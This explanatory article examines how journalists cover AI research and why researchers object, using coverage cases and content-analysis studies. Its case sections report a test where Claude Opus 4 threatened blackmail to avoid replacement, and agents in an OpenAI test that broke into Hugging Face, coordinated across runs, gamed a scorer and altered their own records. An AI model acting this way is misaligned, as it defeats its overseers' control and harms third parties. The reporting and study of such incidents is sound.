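# News coverage of AI research and the gap between journalists and researchers on transformative AI

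## Who reports on AI, who researches it and what "transformative AI" means

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) grew sharply in 2023 and has kept growing. Reporters at technology sites, newspapers, broadcasters and one-person newsletters write mostly about the work of researchers at companies, universities and nonprofits. Many of those researchers think reporters cover AI badly. Many also expect AI to become far more powerful, and much sooner, than most journalists think likely.

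Daniel Filan (2025) asked the journalist Shakeel Hashim for his general view of the AI media in *38.4 - Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, an episode of Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP recorded in late 2024. Hashim thought that AI journalism gets too few resources given how much the subject may come to matter, and that journalists' views of AI are still far from those of the people who build it. He called some of that distance warranted, since scepticism is part of a journalist's job, but he worried that reporters who do not engage with ideas that many AI researchers hold will be unable to keep up with events.

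Hashim was then grants director and journalist in residence at Tarbell, a nonprofit that funds AI journalism, so his claim that AI journalism lacks money is also an argument for his employer's existence. He was speaking at a workshop for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend and who probably take very powerful AI more seriously than the average computer scientist does. He may still be right, but his two claims need different kinds of evidence. Reporters are easy to count, but a gap between two groups' beliefs is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which group should change its views.

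### Transformative AI and AGI

Hashim called the subject of the dispute "transformative AI or AGI or whatever you want to call it", meaning AI that can do all, or very nearly all, of what a human can do. That is good enough for conversation, but the two terms originally had different meanings, and a reporter who treats them as synonyms can misstate a researcher's claim.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He also gave a more detailed definition, which a system could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop some other technology that then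 drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages. Or it could be a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

Whether an AI counts as transformative depends on its effects on the world, not on how closely it resembles a human mind. A system that greatly sped up a few important sciences but was useless at everything else might qualify. Karnofsky conceded that his detailed version was "far from precise" and that neither definition strictly implied the other.

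In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything that followed the Black Death or the two world wars. Reporters who cover product launches hear "transformative" applied to far smaller changes, so they may reasonably take a researcher's use of the word as an ordinary sales claim. Specialists also lack a precise definition. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four published definitions, finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposes separate levels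 of transformation instead.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, meaning mental work such as writing, programming or analysing data. Here the yardstick is ability. The term "lacks a universal definition", as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts it, and the versions in circulation differ in ways that matter:

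- OpenAI, in its charter of 2018, means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mean a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks.
- Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mean an AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

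Plumbing is economically valuable but mostly not a cognitive task, so robots matter to OpenAI's definition in a way they don't to the one from Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI's definition also requires AI to outperform humans, though only at "most" work, while Bengio and colleagues require it to match humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues came closest to a measurable definition. They sorted the tests psychologists use on people into ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, and scored AI models on each. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with very uneven results across areas and a serious weakness in long-term memory. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

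More evidence may not settle whether an AI system counts as AGI. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI. The paper applies to AGI the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea that some words both describe and appraise a thing, so competent speakers keep disputing how to apply them however much they learn. A journalist therefore cannot simply look up whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's own emphasis has also changed. The principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the company's charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

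Some apparent disagreements about when transformative AI will arrive disappear once people define their terms. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked, distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system. Later, products and workplaces adopt it. Later still, it affects productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be correct, so an article that presented them as disagreeing would be mistaken. The choice of question matters as much. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full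 automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues add that much disagreement remains even when everyone uses the same definition and looks at the same data.

### The researchers

An AI researcher is anyone who does technical or safety research on AI, and their employer affects what they know and can say. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models, and their researchers see these systems months before the public does. Those researchers' pay, which often includes shares, also depends on how well the systems do. University researchers are freer to criticise the companies but usually have to work with whatever the companies release. Other researchers work at nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, or at government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute.

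Outsiders depend on the companies too. *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough and exciting* (Rose, 2026) is an interview with Brett Neely, an editor who oversees AI coverage at the American public broadcaster NPR. Neely described a story by his colleague Huo Jingnan in which third-party evaluators complained that they get too little time to test models before release.

In his interview, Hashim used "people in the industry" and "AI researchers" interchangeably. The two groups overlap, but the difference matters to a reporter judging whether a forecast is disinterested. Employment is also an imperfect guide to opinion. Jacob Coxon, for example, was a researcher at Anthropic who resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns. Rose thinks his departure drew more attention to AI than any story before it.

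### The outlets

Filan found it odd that AI had so little trade press, when pig farmers, he believed, can get a weekly newsletter full of pork statistics. Hashim replied that The Verge, TechCrunch, Ars Technica, VentureBeat and the technology sections of the big news organisations fill that role. Filan guessed that this was because people who work in technology also buy a lot of it, so one site can serve both engineers and people choosing a laptop. If so, research coverage on these sites also has to interest readers who came for advice on what to buy.

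National newspapers are the next large group, and according to Hashim, The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal all had people dedicated to AI by late 2024. He thought technology, like politics, had become too important to leave to specialist titles. The Times has a large technology staff and is still adding to it. Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times hires two new reporters on Tech team* (2026) names Cory Weinberg and Grace Kay as the latest arrivals. Magazines and broadcasters have also expanded their coverage. *Growing TIME's AI Coverage* (TIME, 2026) announced two senior correspondents, a plan to publish the magazine's AI newsletter five days a week, and a Washington forum for AI leaders, where TIME will host some of the people it covers.

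Subscription business outlets, such as The Information and Bloomberg, sell to readers who want company news before other people get it. They mostly report on funding rounds, executive departures and unannounced products, and they cover a research paper mainly when it bears on a company's prospects.

Independent newsletters and podcasts also cover AI. Hashim writes the newsletter Transformer, whose weekly digest gives most items about a sentence each because, he said, nobody can otherwise keep track of a week's AI news. He also publishes his own reporting there, including on the lobbying against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Policymakers and other journalists read it, so a small newsletter can influence what larger outlets cover. Podcasts like AXRP let a researcher talk at length to a host who knows the field, but they mainly reach people who already care about the subject.

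### From a result to a headline

AI news stories tend to start with an announcement. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* compares the coverage to the shockwave after a bomb, with a new model or study as the explosion. Suppose the announcement is a result like GPT-5's 57 percent score, and it reaches a newspaper in the ordinary way.

Researchers have the first say in how their work is presented, since they decide what to measure, which number goes in the summary and when to release it. AI researchers commonly begin with a preprint, a manuscript released before other scientists have reviewed it, and some never take it further. A company can skip the manuscript and publish a post on its own website, in which case its staff also decide which tests to leave out.

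Next, the authors or a press office decide who hears about the result and when. They can send a press release to everyone at once, or brief selected reporters under an embargo, which means the reporters receive the material early and agree not to publish before a set time. An embargo gives a careful reporter time to read the paper and call someone who doubts it. It also lets the source choose which reporters are briefed and what day the coverage appears.

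The reporter decides whether to propose a story and whom to quote. Those decisions depend heavily on whether the reporter has a beat, a subject they cover continuously, such as the courts or health. Someone on the AI beat will know which psychologist or computer scientist to call about a test of machine intelligence. A general reporter with a two-hour deadline may have only the press release and the people named in it.

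The reporter and editor both weigh the result's news value, which journalists usually judge by factors such as novelty, consequence, conflict, surprise and the fame of those involved. By that standard, a single score for a famous model makes a better story than the uneven profile across ten areas, although the profile is more informative. Novelty matters a great deal. "The system rewards what's new to the marketplace," Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow, and a story can suffer from being even a day late.

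An editor decides whether a story runs, how long it is and what further questions the reporter must answer first. Editors also respond to demand from their audience and from other parts of their organisation. Neely told Rose that after Coxon's resignation, both NPR's audience and its news magazine programmes wanted more about AI. One of the pieces Neely edited the following week was a basic conversation about why anyone fears for humanity and how much of that fear is hyperbole.

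The headline comes last, and at most newspapers an editor writes it rather than the reporter. "AI is more than halfway to human intelligence" would be misleading, even though it would fit the space and an editor could cite the 57 percent to support it. A score based on one group's definition doesn't measure how much of the work is done, and the missing 43 percent includes long-term memory, where the models did worst. A researcher who objects will probably write to the reporter, who may have disliked the headline just as much. At an independent newsletter, one person often reports, edits and writes the headlines, which avoids such misdirected complaints but also removes a chance to catch mistakes.

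No step in this sequence requires anyone to revisit the result later. Porto complains that AI coverage lacks follow-up, and that reporters have often moved on to the next release by the time anyone could tell whether a product worked or whether people adopted it.

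## What researchers call bad coverage

A researcher who calls an article bad may mean that it has a number wrong, that the headline is silly, or that the newspaper should have covered something else. There are at least six such complaints, and it helps to keep them separate because a correction can fix a wrong number but not the choice of subject.

The clearest kind of bad coverage is factual error. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed one of the report's findings to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers. The panel had 24 members, a figure given in the article's next paragraph. The "hundreds" were the 475 people who answered the panel's survey, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI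 research* (2025).

An article can also get its facts right but exaggerate their significance. In 2019 CNN reported that AI might diagnose disease as well as medical specialists do. The study it covered had found that fewer than 1 percent of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted near the end of the article considered this the real news. The example comes from *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a post on AI as Normal Technology by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. CNN illustrated the story with a robot arm shaking a human hand, though the study was about finding patterns in medical images. Misleading pictures and headlines are a separate complaint, since the text beneath them may be accurate.

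Other articles leave out the conditions of a test, so a reader learns that an algorithm is 90 percent accurate but not what it is accurate at. Others describe software as if it were a person, with feelings or intentions that nobody has shown it to have.

The complaint of neglect is about coverage as a whole. Filan told Hashim that magazines ran sympathetic profiles of people who expect dangerous AI soon, but he would bet that The New York Times had published no big column in the previous month on whether Harris or Trump would handle an AGI catastrophe better. He admitted that he didn't read the Times, and according to a note in the transcript, such a column appeared a few days later. Kapoor and Narayanan also complain of neglect, but they think that talk of AI wiping out humanity crowds out present problems, such as bias and tools that don't work.

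### Kapoor and Narayanan's eighteen pitfalls

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) drew on more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat for *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, which arranges the pitfalls under four headings. Most of them can instead be grouped by complaint, as follows.

| Complaint | Pitfalls on the checklist |
|---|---|
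| Factual error | False claims about what a tool can do; incorrect claims about what a study reports |
| Exaggeration | Hyperbole; uncritical comparison with historical transformations; unjustified claims about future progress; deep-sounding terms for banal actions; comparison with human skills |
| Software as a person | Attributing agency to AI; comparison with human intelligence |
| Omitted conditions | No discussion of limitations; limitations played down; limitations presented as the view of "skeptics"; performance numbers without caveats; human labour played down |
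| Headlines and pictures | Suggestive imagery |
| Neglect | None |

Two of the remaining three concern sourcing: treating a company's staff as neutral parties and reusing its publicity terms. The last is calling AI systems inscrutable black boxes, which the authors say lets developers escape responsibility for their design choices.

The list shows that these faults occur in serious newspapers, but not how often. Seven of its eighteen examples come from one 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, a product for grading homework. Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 problems in that feature. One was a claim that studies had shown that machine learning raises student performance, although the study the Times cited for this doesn't mention machine learning.

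Nearly all the pitfalls make AI look more capable, more useful or more independent than it is. None covers articles that make it look less so, and some of the advice is now out of date as a result. In 2021 the Times predicted that clumsy chatbots would eventually become truly conversational, and the checklist cites this as an unjustified claim about future progress. Two months after the checklist appeared, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to the lack of evidence still stands, but a reporter who took the list as a guide to what was likely would have been badly prepared. They also warned against implying that AI systems might soon act without human supervision. Companies now build agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision. *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a teaching handbook, reprints the list, so journalism teachers may still be handing it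 out unchanged.

### The AAAI survey

A survey in the same AAAI report that Gizmodo covered measured researchers' general dissatisfaction. It asked for reactions to the statement "The current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development." Of those who responded, 47 percent disagreed and another 32 percent strongly disagreed, for a total of 79 percent. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who chaired that part of the panel's work, reports the result in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* and takes it to mean that perception is overblown.

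The figure is weaker than it looks. Only 36 percent of the survey's respondents, about 170 people, chose to answer the questions on this theme, and the chapter warns that they selected themselves. People annoyed by hype had more reason than others to answer. The statement also doesn't specify whether the public overestimates or underestimates AI, so a researcher who thinks the public badly underestimates it could disagree with the statement as firmly as Brooks does. Another answer suggests that most respondents did have hype in mind, since 74 percent agreed that hype drives the direction of AI research. But that question asked how the mismatch was hindering research, which presupposed that it was.

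The statement also didn't mention the news, so the "perception" it referred to could come from advertising, social media or the chatbots themselves. The survey's closest reference to journalism was a proposal for a community effort to educate the public, "including the press and the VCs" (venture capitalists), about the variety of AI techniques, which 87 percent supported. A community effort to fact-check claims about AI had 78 percent support. The chapter also reports 59 percent support for a public repository of predictions, but its breakdown of 40 percent who agreed and 29 percent who strongly agreed adds up to 69 percent.

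### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

The best-known case of bad AI coverage began with *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory. The researchers trained programs to bargain in English over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. The programs first learned to imitate negotiations between people, then practised against each other and were rewarded for getting a better share. When both programs kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language because nothing rewarded good English. The researchers therefore kept one of the two fixed. The paper mentions this only as a detail of the method.

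Some weeks later, The Telegraph ran the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Independent had much the same story, and the technology site BGR added that engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. There were no robots, and researchers routinely change the settings of an experiment. Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, called the coverage clickbait and irresponsible. He pointed out that if adjusting an experiment counted as shutting down AI, every AI researcher did it whenever they stopped a program. The BBC and Gizmodo published corrections of the story within days.

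The press added the panic, but reporters got the idea of an invented language from Facebook and the researchers. The company's post about the paper had described the agents as developing their own language for negotiating, and Batra had told Fast Company that such agents invent codewords.

### Claude Opus 4 and blackmail, 2025

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and the tests it underwent. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It was also instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In a version where the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the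 affair in 84 percent of runs.

Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only accept replacement or resort to blackmail. When it had more options, according to the system card, the model strongly preferred milder means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both headlines leave out that the company, the engineer and the affair were invented. The articles include this and explain that the scenario left the model little choice, so a researcher who read only the headlines could fairly criticize them but not the reporters.

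Dismissing the result because the scenario was artificial is also a mistake, because Anthropic designed the test to find out whether the model would ever do such a thing, and it did. But the 84 percent rate applies to one contrived situation, not to ordinary use. Anthropic described the model's extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models. The system card contains both the 84 percent figure and that description, so two reporters could each quote one accurately and give readers opposite impressions.

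### The Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. Agents running the test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21.

Five weeks later, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and were looking for ways to fool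 its automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although their logs show they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The investigators also faced limits. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. Their investigation did not cover the company's safeguards. Their report is still a much better reference than anything reporters had in July.

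Early reports gave the agents a different motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, citing OpenAI, said the agents broke in "to steal solutions" to the test. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* also said they were looking for hidden answers. These reporters had little besides the company's first account to go on, so they weren't careless. After METR published, Shivam wrote in India's Business Standard, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, that the agents had first set out to cheat the scorer.

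### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Most of the argument was over the word "rogue". Geo News used it in the headline *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), as did Scientific American in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) was more careful and attributed the claim to the company. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit critical of the industry, calling the coverage abysmal. One headline in that post comes from the Austrian broadcaster ORF, which reported that AI had broken out and hacked another company's platform, a description that fits METR's findings well.

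Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thought the coverage was far too frightening. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, he complained that The Wall Street Journal had called the event "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and that the Associated Press had brought up *The Terminator*. He argued that the test was meant to measure breaking into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* made a similar argument.

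In *Going rogue*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, found little or nothing to object to in the facts of the Live Science article but called its framing "deeply misleading". He accepted that the agents were still pursuing the goal they were given. But so is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that destroys everything because its makers told it to produce paperclips and set no limits. If "rogue" doesn't cover that machine, he argued, then learning that an AI didn't go rogue is no comfort. The blogger Scott Alexander made much the same objection in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Häggström was also answering a robotics professor who had suggested to a Swedish newspaper that the whole affair might be a publicity stunt.

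Researchers objected to hype, alarm and dismissal over the same few days of news, and some made more than one of these complaints. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, relayed a software engineer's remark that OpenAI's account read like marketing, and then called the incident a wake-up call.

Much of the quarrel over "rogue" is about its definition. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals of its own. An article could avoid the problem by giving both facts and leaving the word out. METR's report counts against one part of Newport's case. Newport, who wrote before the report appeared, described a single model making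 a quirky plan that its software carried out. The report describes a stranger event, in which hundreds of agents divided up work and some tampered with the records of what they had done.

### Errors after the evidence was in

Some reporters made errors even after August 26, when they could check METR's report. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that 700 agents found a way to communicate. About 1,200 did, and 700 is the number that attacked Hugging Face.

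The conservative site Townhall made a more consequential mistake in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), which reduced the incident to "one model run 1,200 times". One internal model did account for most of the activity, but METR found that more than one model was involved, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The phrase also omits the main finding, that separate runs cooperated. Townhall took its conclusion, that the failure was chiefly human, from an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that drew partly on METR. That conclusion may be correct, but METR's investigators didn't assess it.

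Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) told readers that OpenAI had deliberately turned off safety guardrails for the test. If a story omits this, readers may assume that the ChatGPT on their phone could carry out the same hack. But including it may lead them to conclude that nothing went wrong, even though OpenAI had expected the test environment to contain the agents.

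### Writing about agents as people

In late August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a "plain English" account of the incident in which civilisations of agents felt frustration, formed a conspiracy and died. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called it "dangerously misleading", and Marcus (2026) repeated the phrase in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. The style spread to newspapers. *Why AI Isn’t Conscious*, by Roberts, quotes a New York Times article by Kevin Roose in which some agents "set aside their qualms" and others were conscientious objectors.

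Olson (2026) argued in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that such stories distract from the failures of the people at OpenAI. Yet her column begins with agents that "deceived their human overseers". Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reported that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", since nearly all their trickery was aimed at the automatic scorer. Olson also wrote that the attacks on Hugging Face began in May, but METR dates their start to July 11.

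Greenblatt's sentence shows how hard the habit is to avoid, because "motivated" is also a word for people. His summary refers to "sacrificial" agents (the quotation marks are his), and METR's full report describes agents expressing great excitement. Seth would rule out nearly all of this language, since he believes agents don't want or think anything. But some of these words describe behavior. A reader can check the logs to see whether agents shared information, divided up tasks or gave a reason for joining the attack, though not whether an agent felt frustrated. A reporter who kept "coordinated" and cut "felt" would lose little and would meet most of the objection.

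The Associated Press now gives stricter advice, warning journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Anika Collier Navaroli quotes this warning in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026). She thinks reporters make matters worse by borrowing the humanlike language companies use to describe their AI systems.

### The journalists' reply

Journalists answer, first, that they don't work for researchers. A scientist may dislike an article because it includes critics' views or reports who profits, and those are reasons to publish it. Some researchers agree. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation complained in Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* that reporters simply repeat what a model's makers say and become "a PR machine". Garance Burke, who helped write the Associated Press's guidance on AI,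 told the Reuters Institute that reporters should be wary of how developers describe their own tools. If she and Birhane are right, an article that pleases the researchers it covers isn't necessarily good.

Reporters can reasonably say in the Claude case that editors usually write the headlines. That defence is weak in the Facebook case because the articles themselves repeated the shutdown story.

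Journalists' best answer is that many of the phrases researchers object to came from researchers themselves. The talk of an invented language came from Facebook, and "blackmail" is Anthropic's word. OpenAI called the July break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", which many observers saw as an attempt to shift blame from its staff to its AI, according to Hendrix (2026) in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, similarly criticized the "rogue" framing because he thought it let the companies avoid admitting that they had botched their experiment.

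A reporter on deadline can hardly avoid starting from the announcement. That excuses the July stories about stolen answers, but not the 2017 stories about panicking engineers, since no Facebook document mentions such engineers. It also doesn't excuse InfoQ's figure of 700, because METR gave both numbers in the first of its main findings.

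## What studies of AI news have measured

Communication researchers use content analysis to study how common bad articles are, which Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist can't show. They sample articles, code each one by fixed rules and count the results. The counts support the complaint that reporters rely heavily on companies. The findings on hype are mixed, and there is very little evidence from these studies about whether articles describe the research accurately.

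### How a content analysis works

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022 in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Articles were included only if a news database listed AI as a main subject and the title or first paragraph discussed it. A looser rule, such as including any article containing the words "artificial intelligence", would have let in business stories that mention AI in passing and changed the study's percentages.

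Then the researchers write the coding rules. This study had 40 variables, including whether an article mentions benefits or costs, whom it cites and whether it uses the language of hype. The rules involve choices that aren't visible in the final percentage. For example, this study counted any benefit an article mentioned unless the article called it unlikely. An article claiming that AI has found a new drug and one suggesting that it might would therefore get the same code, although a researcher would care a great deal about the difference.

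Three graduate students did the coding. To test whether rules are clear, several coders work on the same articles separately and compare their answers. The plain percentage of matching answers can be misleading. Suppose two coders each call 90 out of 100 articles positive and agree on 84 of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, corrects for this:

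alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, alpha is 1 − (0.16 ÷ 0.18), or about 0.1, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three students generally scored above 0.80.

Larger studies use a language model for most of the coding and compare a sample of its answers with human ones. They usually report an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of items the model put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of items that belong there that the model found).

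Both measures assess consistency. Two coders who don't know whether a diagnostic tool works can still agree completely that an article about it is positive and quotes a professor.

### Whose voices reporters use

The best-known study of sources, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. Industry products, initiatives or announcements prompted nearly 60 percent of the articles. Industry also supplied 33 percent of the unique sources, almost twice academia's 17 percent. These percentages don't measure how critical the coverage was, since an article about a product launch can still be sceptical. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen judged the coverage uncritical after a closer reading, in which they found that outlets frequently amplified companies' self-interested claims and often ignored continuing debates about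 AI's effects.

Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that a Canadian team found much the same. Technology news in Canada tended to be optimistic, newspapers treated AI more as business than as science, and "very few critical voices" appeared in the established media.

Quoting more academics might not have helped much. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each of the 150 most-cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 most-cited in the US in connection with AI since 1980. The 49 academics with ties to industry received 64.8 percent of the mentions but only 18.3 percent of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 had no mentions at all, while the ten most mentioned in each country took at least 70 percent of that country's total. They found no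 statistically significant relation between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often the news mentioned that scholar.

Using a statistical model, Brennen and colleagues estimated that academics with industry ties received about 35 times as many news mentions as those without in the UK, and 21 times as many in the US, though these estimates are very uncertain. They acknowledge that the causation could also run the other way, because companies hire academics who are already famous. They selected people who listed AI or machine learning as their specialty on Google Scholar, so the sample probably left out law professors and sociologists who criticise AI, however often reporters called them.

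Vicsek and colleagues found that articles in their sample were more positive in tone when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. This is some evidence that the choice of source affects the article, but reporters may also feel less need to call an outsider about a tool that plainly works, so the sources may not explain all of the difference.

### Is the coverage hype?

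Studies from before the chatbot boom mostly found favourable coverage. According to Nielsen, Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them. These findings don't show how much of the coverage was hype, since an article can be favourable because the product it describes is useful.

Vicsek and colleagues tried to measure hype, which by their definition requires both talk of revolutions and breakthroughs and a rise in media attention. They found that the three American newspapers were cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. However, they studied coverage from 2021. AI coverage in those newspapers had peaked in 2019 and then declined, and it surged only in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The newspapers could have been less cautious by then.

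João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the start of the surge. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with ChatGPT alongside a good deal of uncertainty about where AI was heading, and they reject the common claim that journalism has systematically hyped AI.

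Their own complaint is that the newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable and treated only its direction as open. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. That is an argument about whom newspapers should quote, and it would need a separate defense even if every article in the sample had treated AI as inevitable.

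Part of the disagreement is about what "hype" means. Vicsek and colleagues reserve the word for enthusiasm but note that other scholars also apply it to dystopian fears. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Under the broader definition, a comparison with nuclear weapons could be hype, and the same articles would support the claim that Magalhães and Smit reject.

The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) coded 498 articles by hand and classed 47 percent as positive and 32 percent as neutral. It recommends more coverage of barriers, limitations and companies that don't use AI. The figures can't represent AI news in general, because the sample consisted of articles about AI in Danish companies, and a company that has adopted a new tool is more likely to invite a reporter in than one that has quietly dropped it.

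### Which risks make the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the harms that news articles attribute to AI. They collected 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and sort the harms, finding at least one in 16,312 articles. The table gives the share of those 16,312 articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article could mention several.

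| Risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
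| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

The 7.2 percent share for existential risk comes to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of all AI articles in the sample. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, and lowest in Africa.

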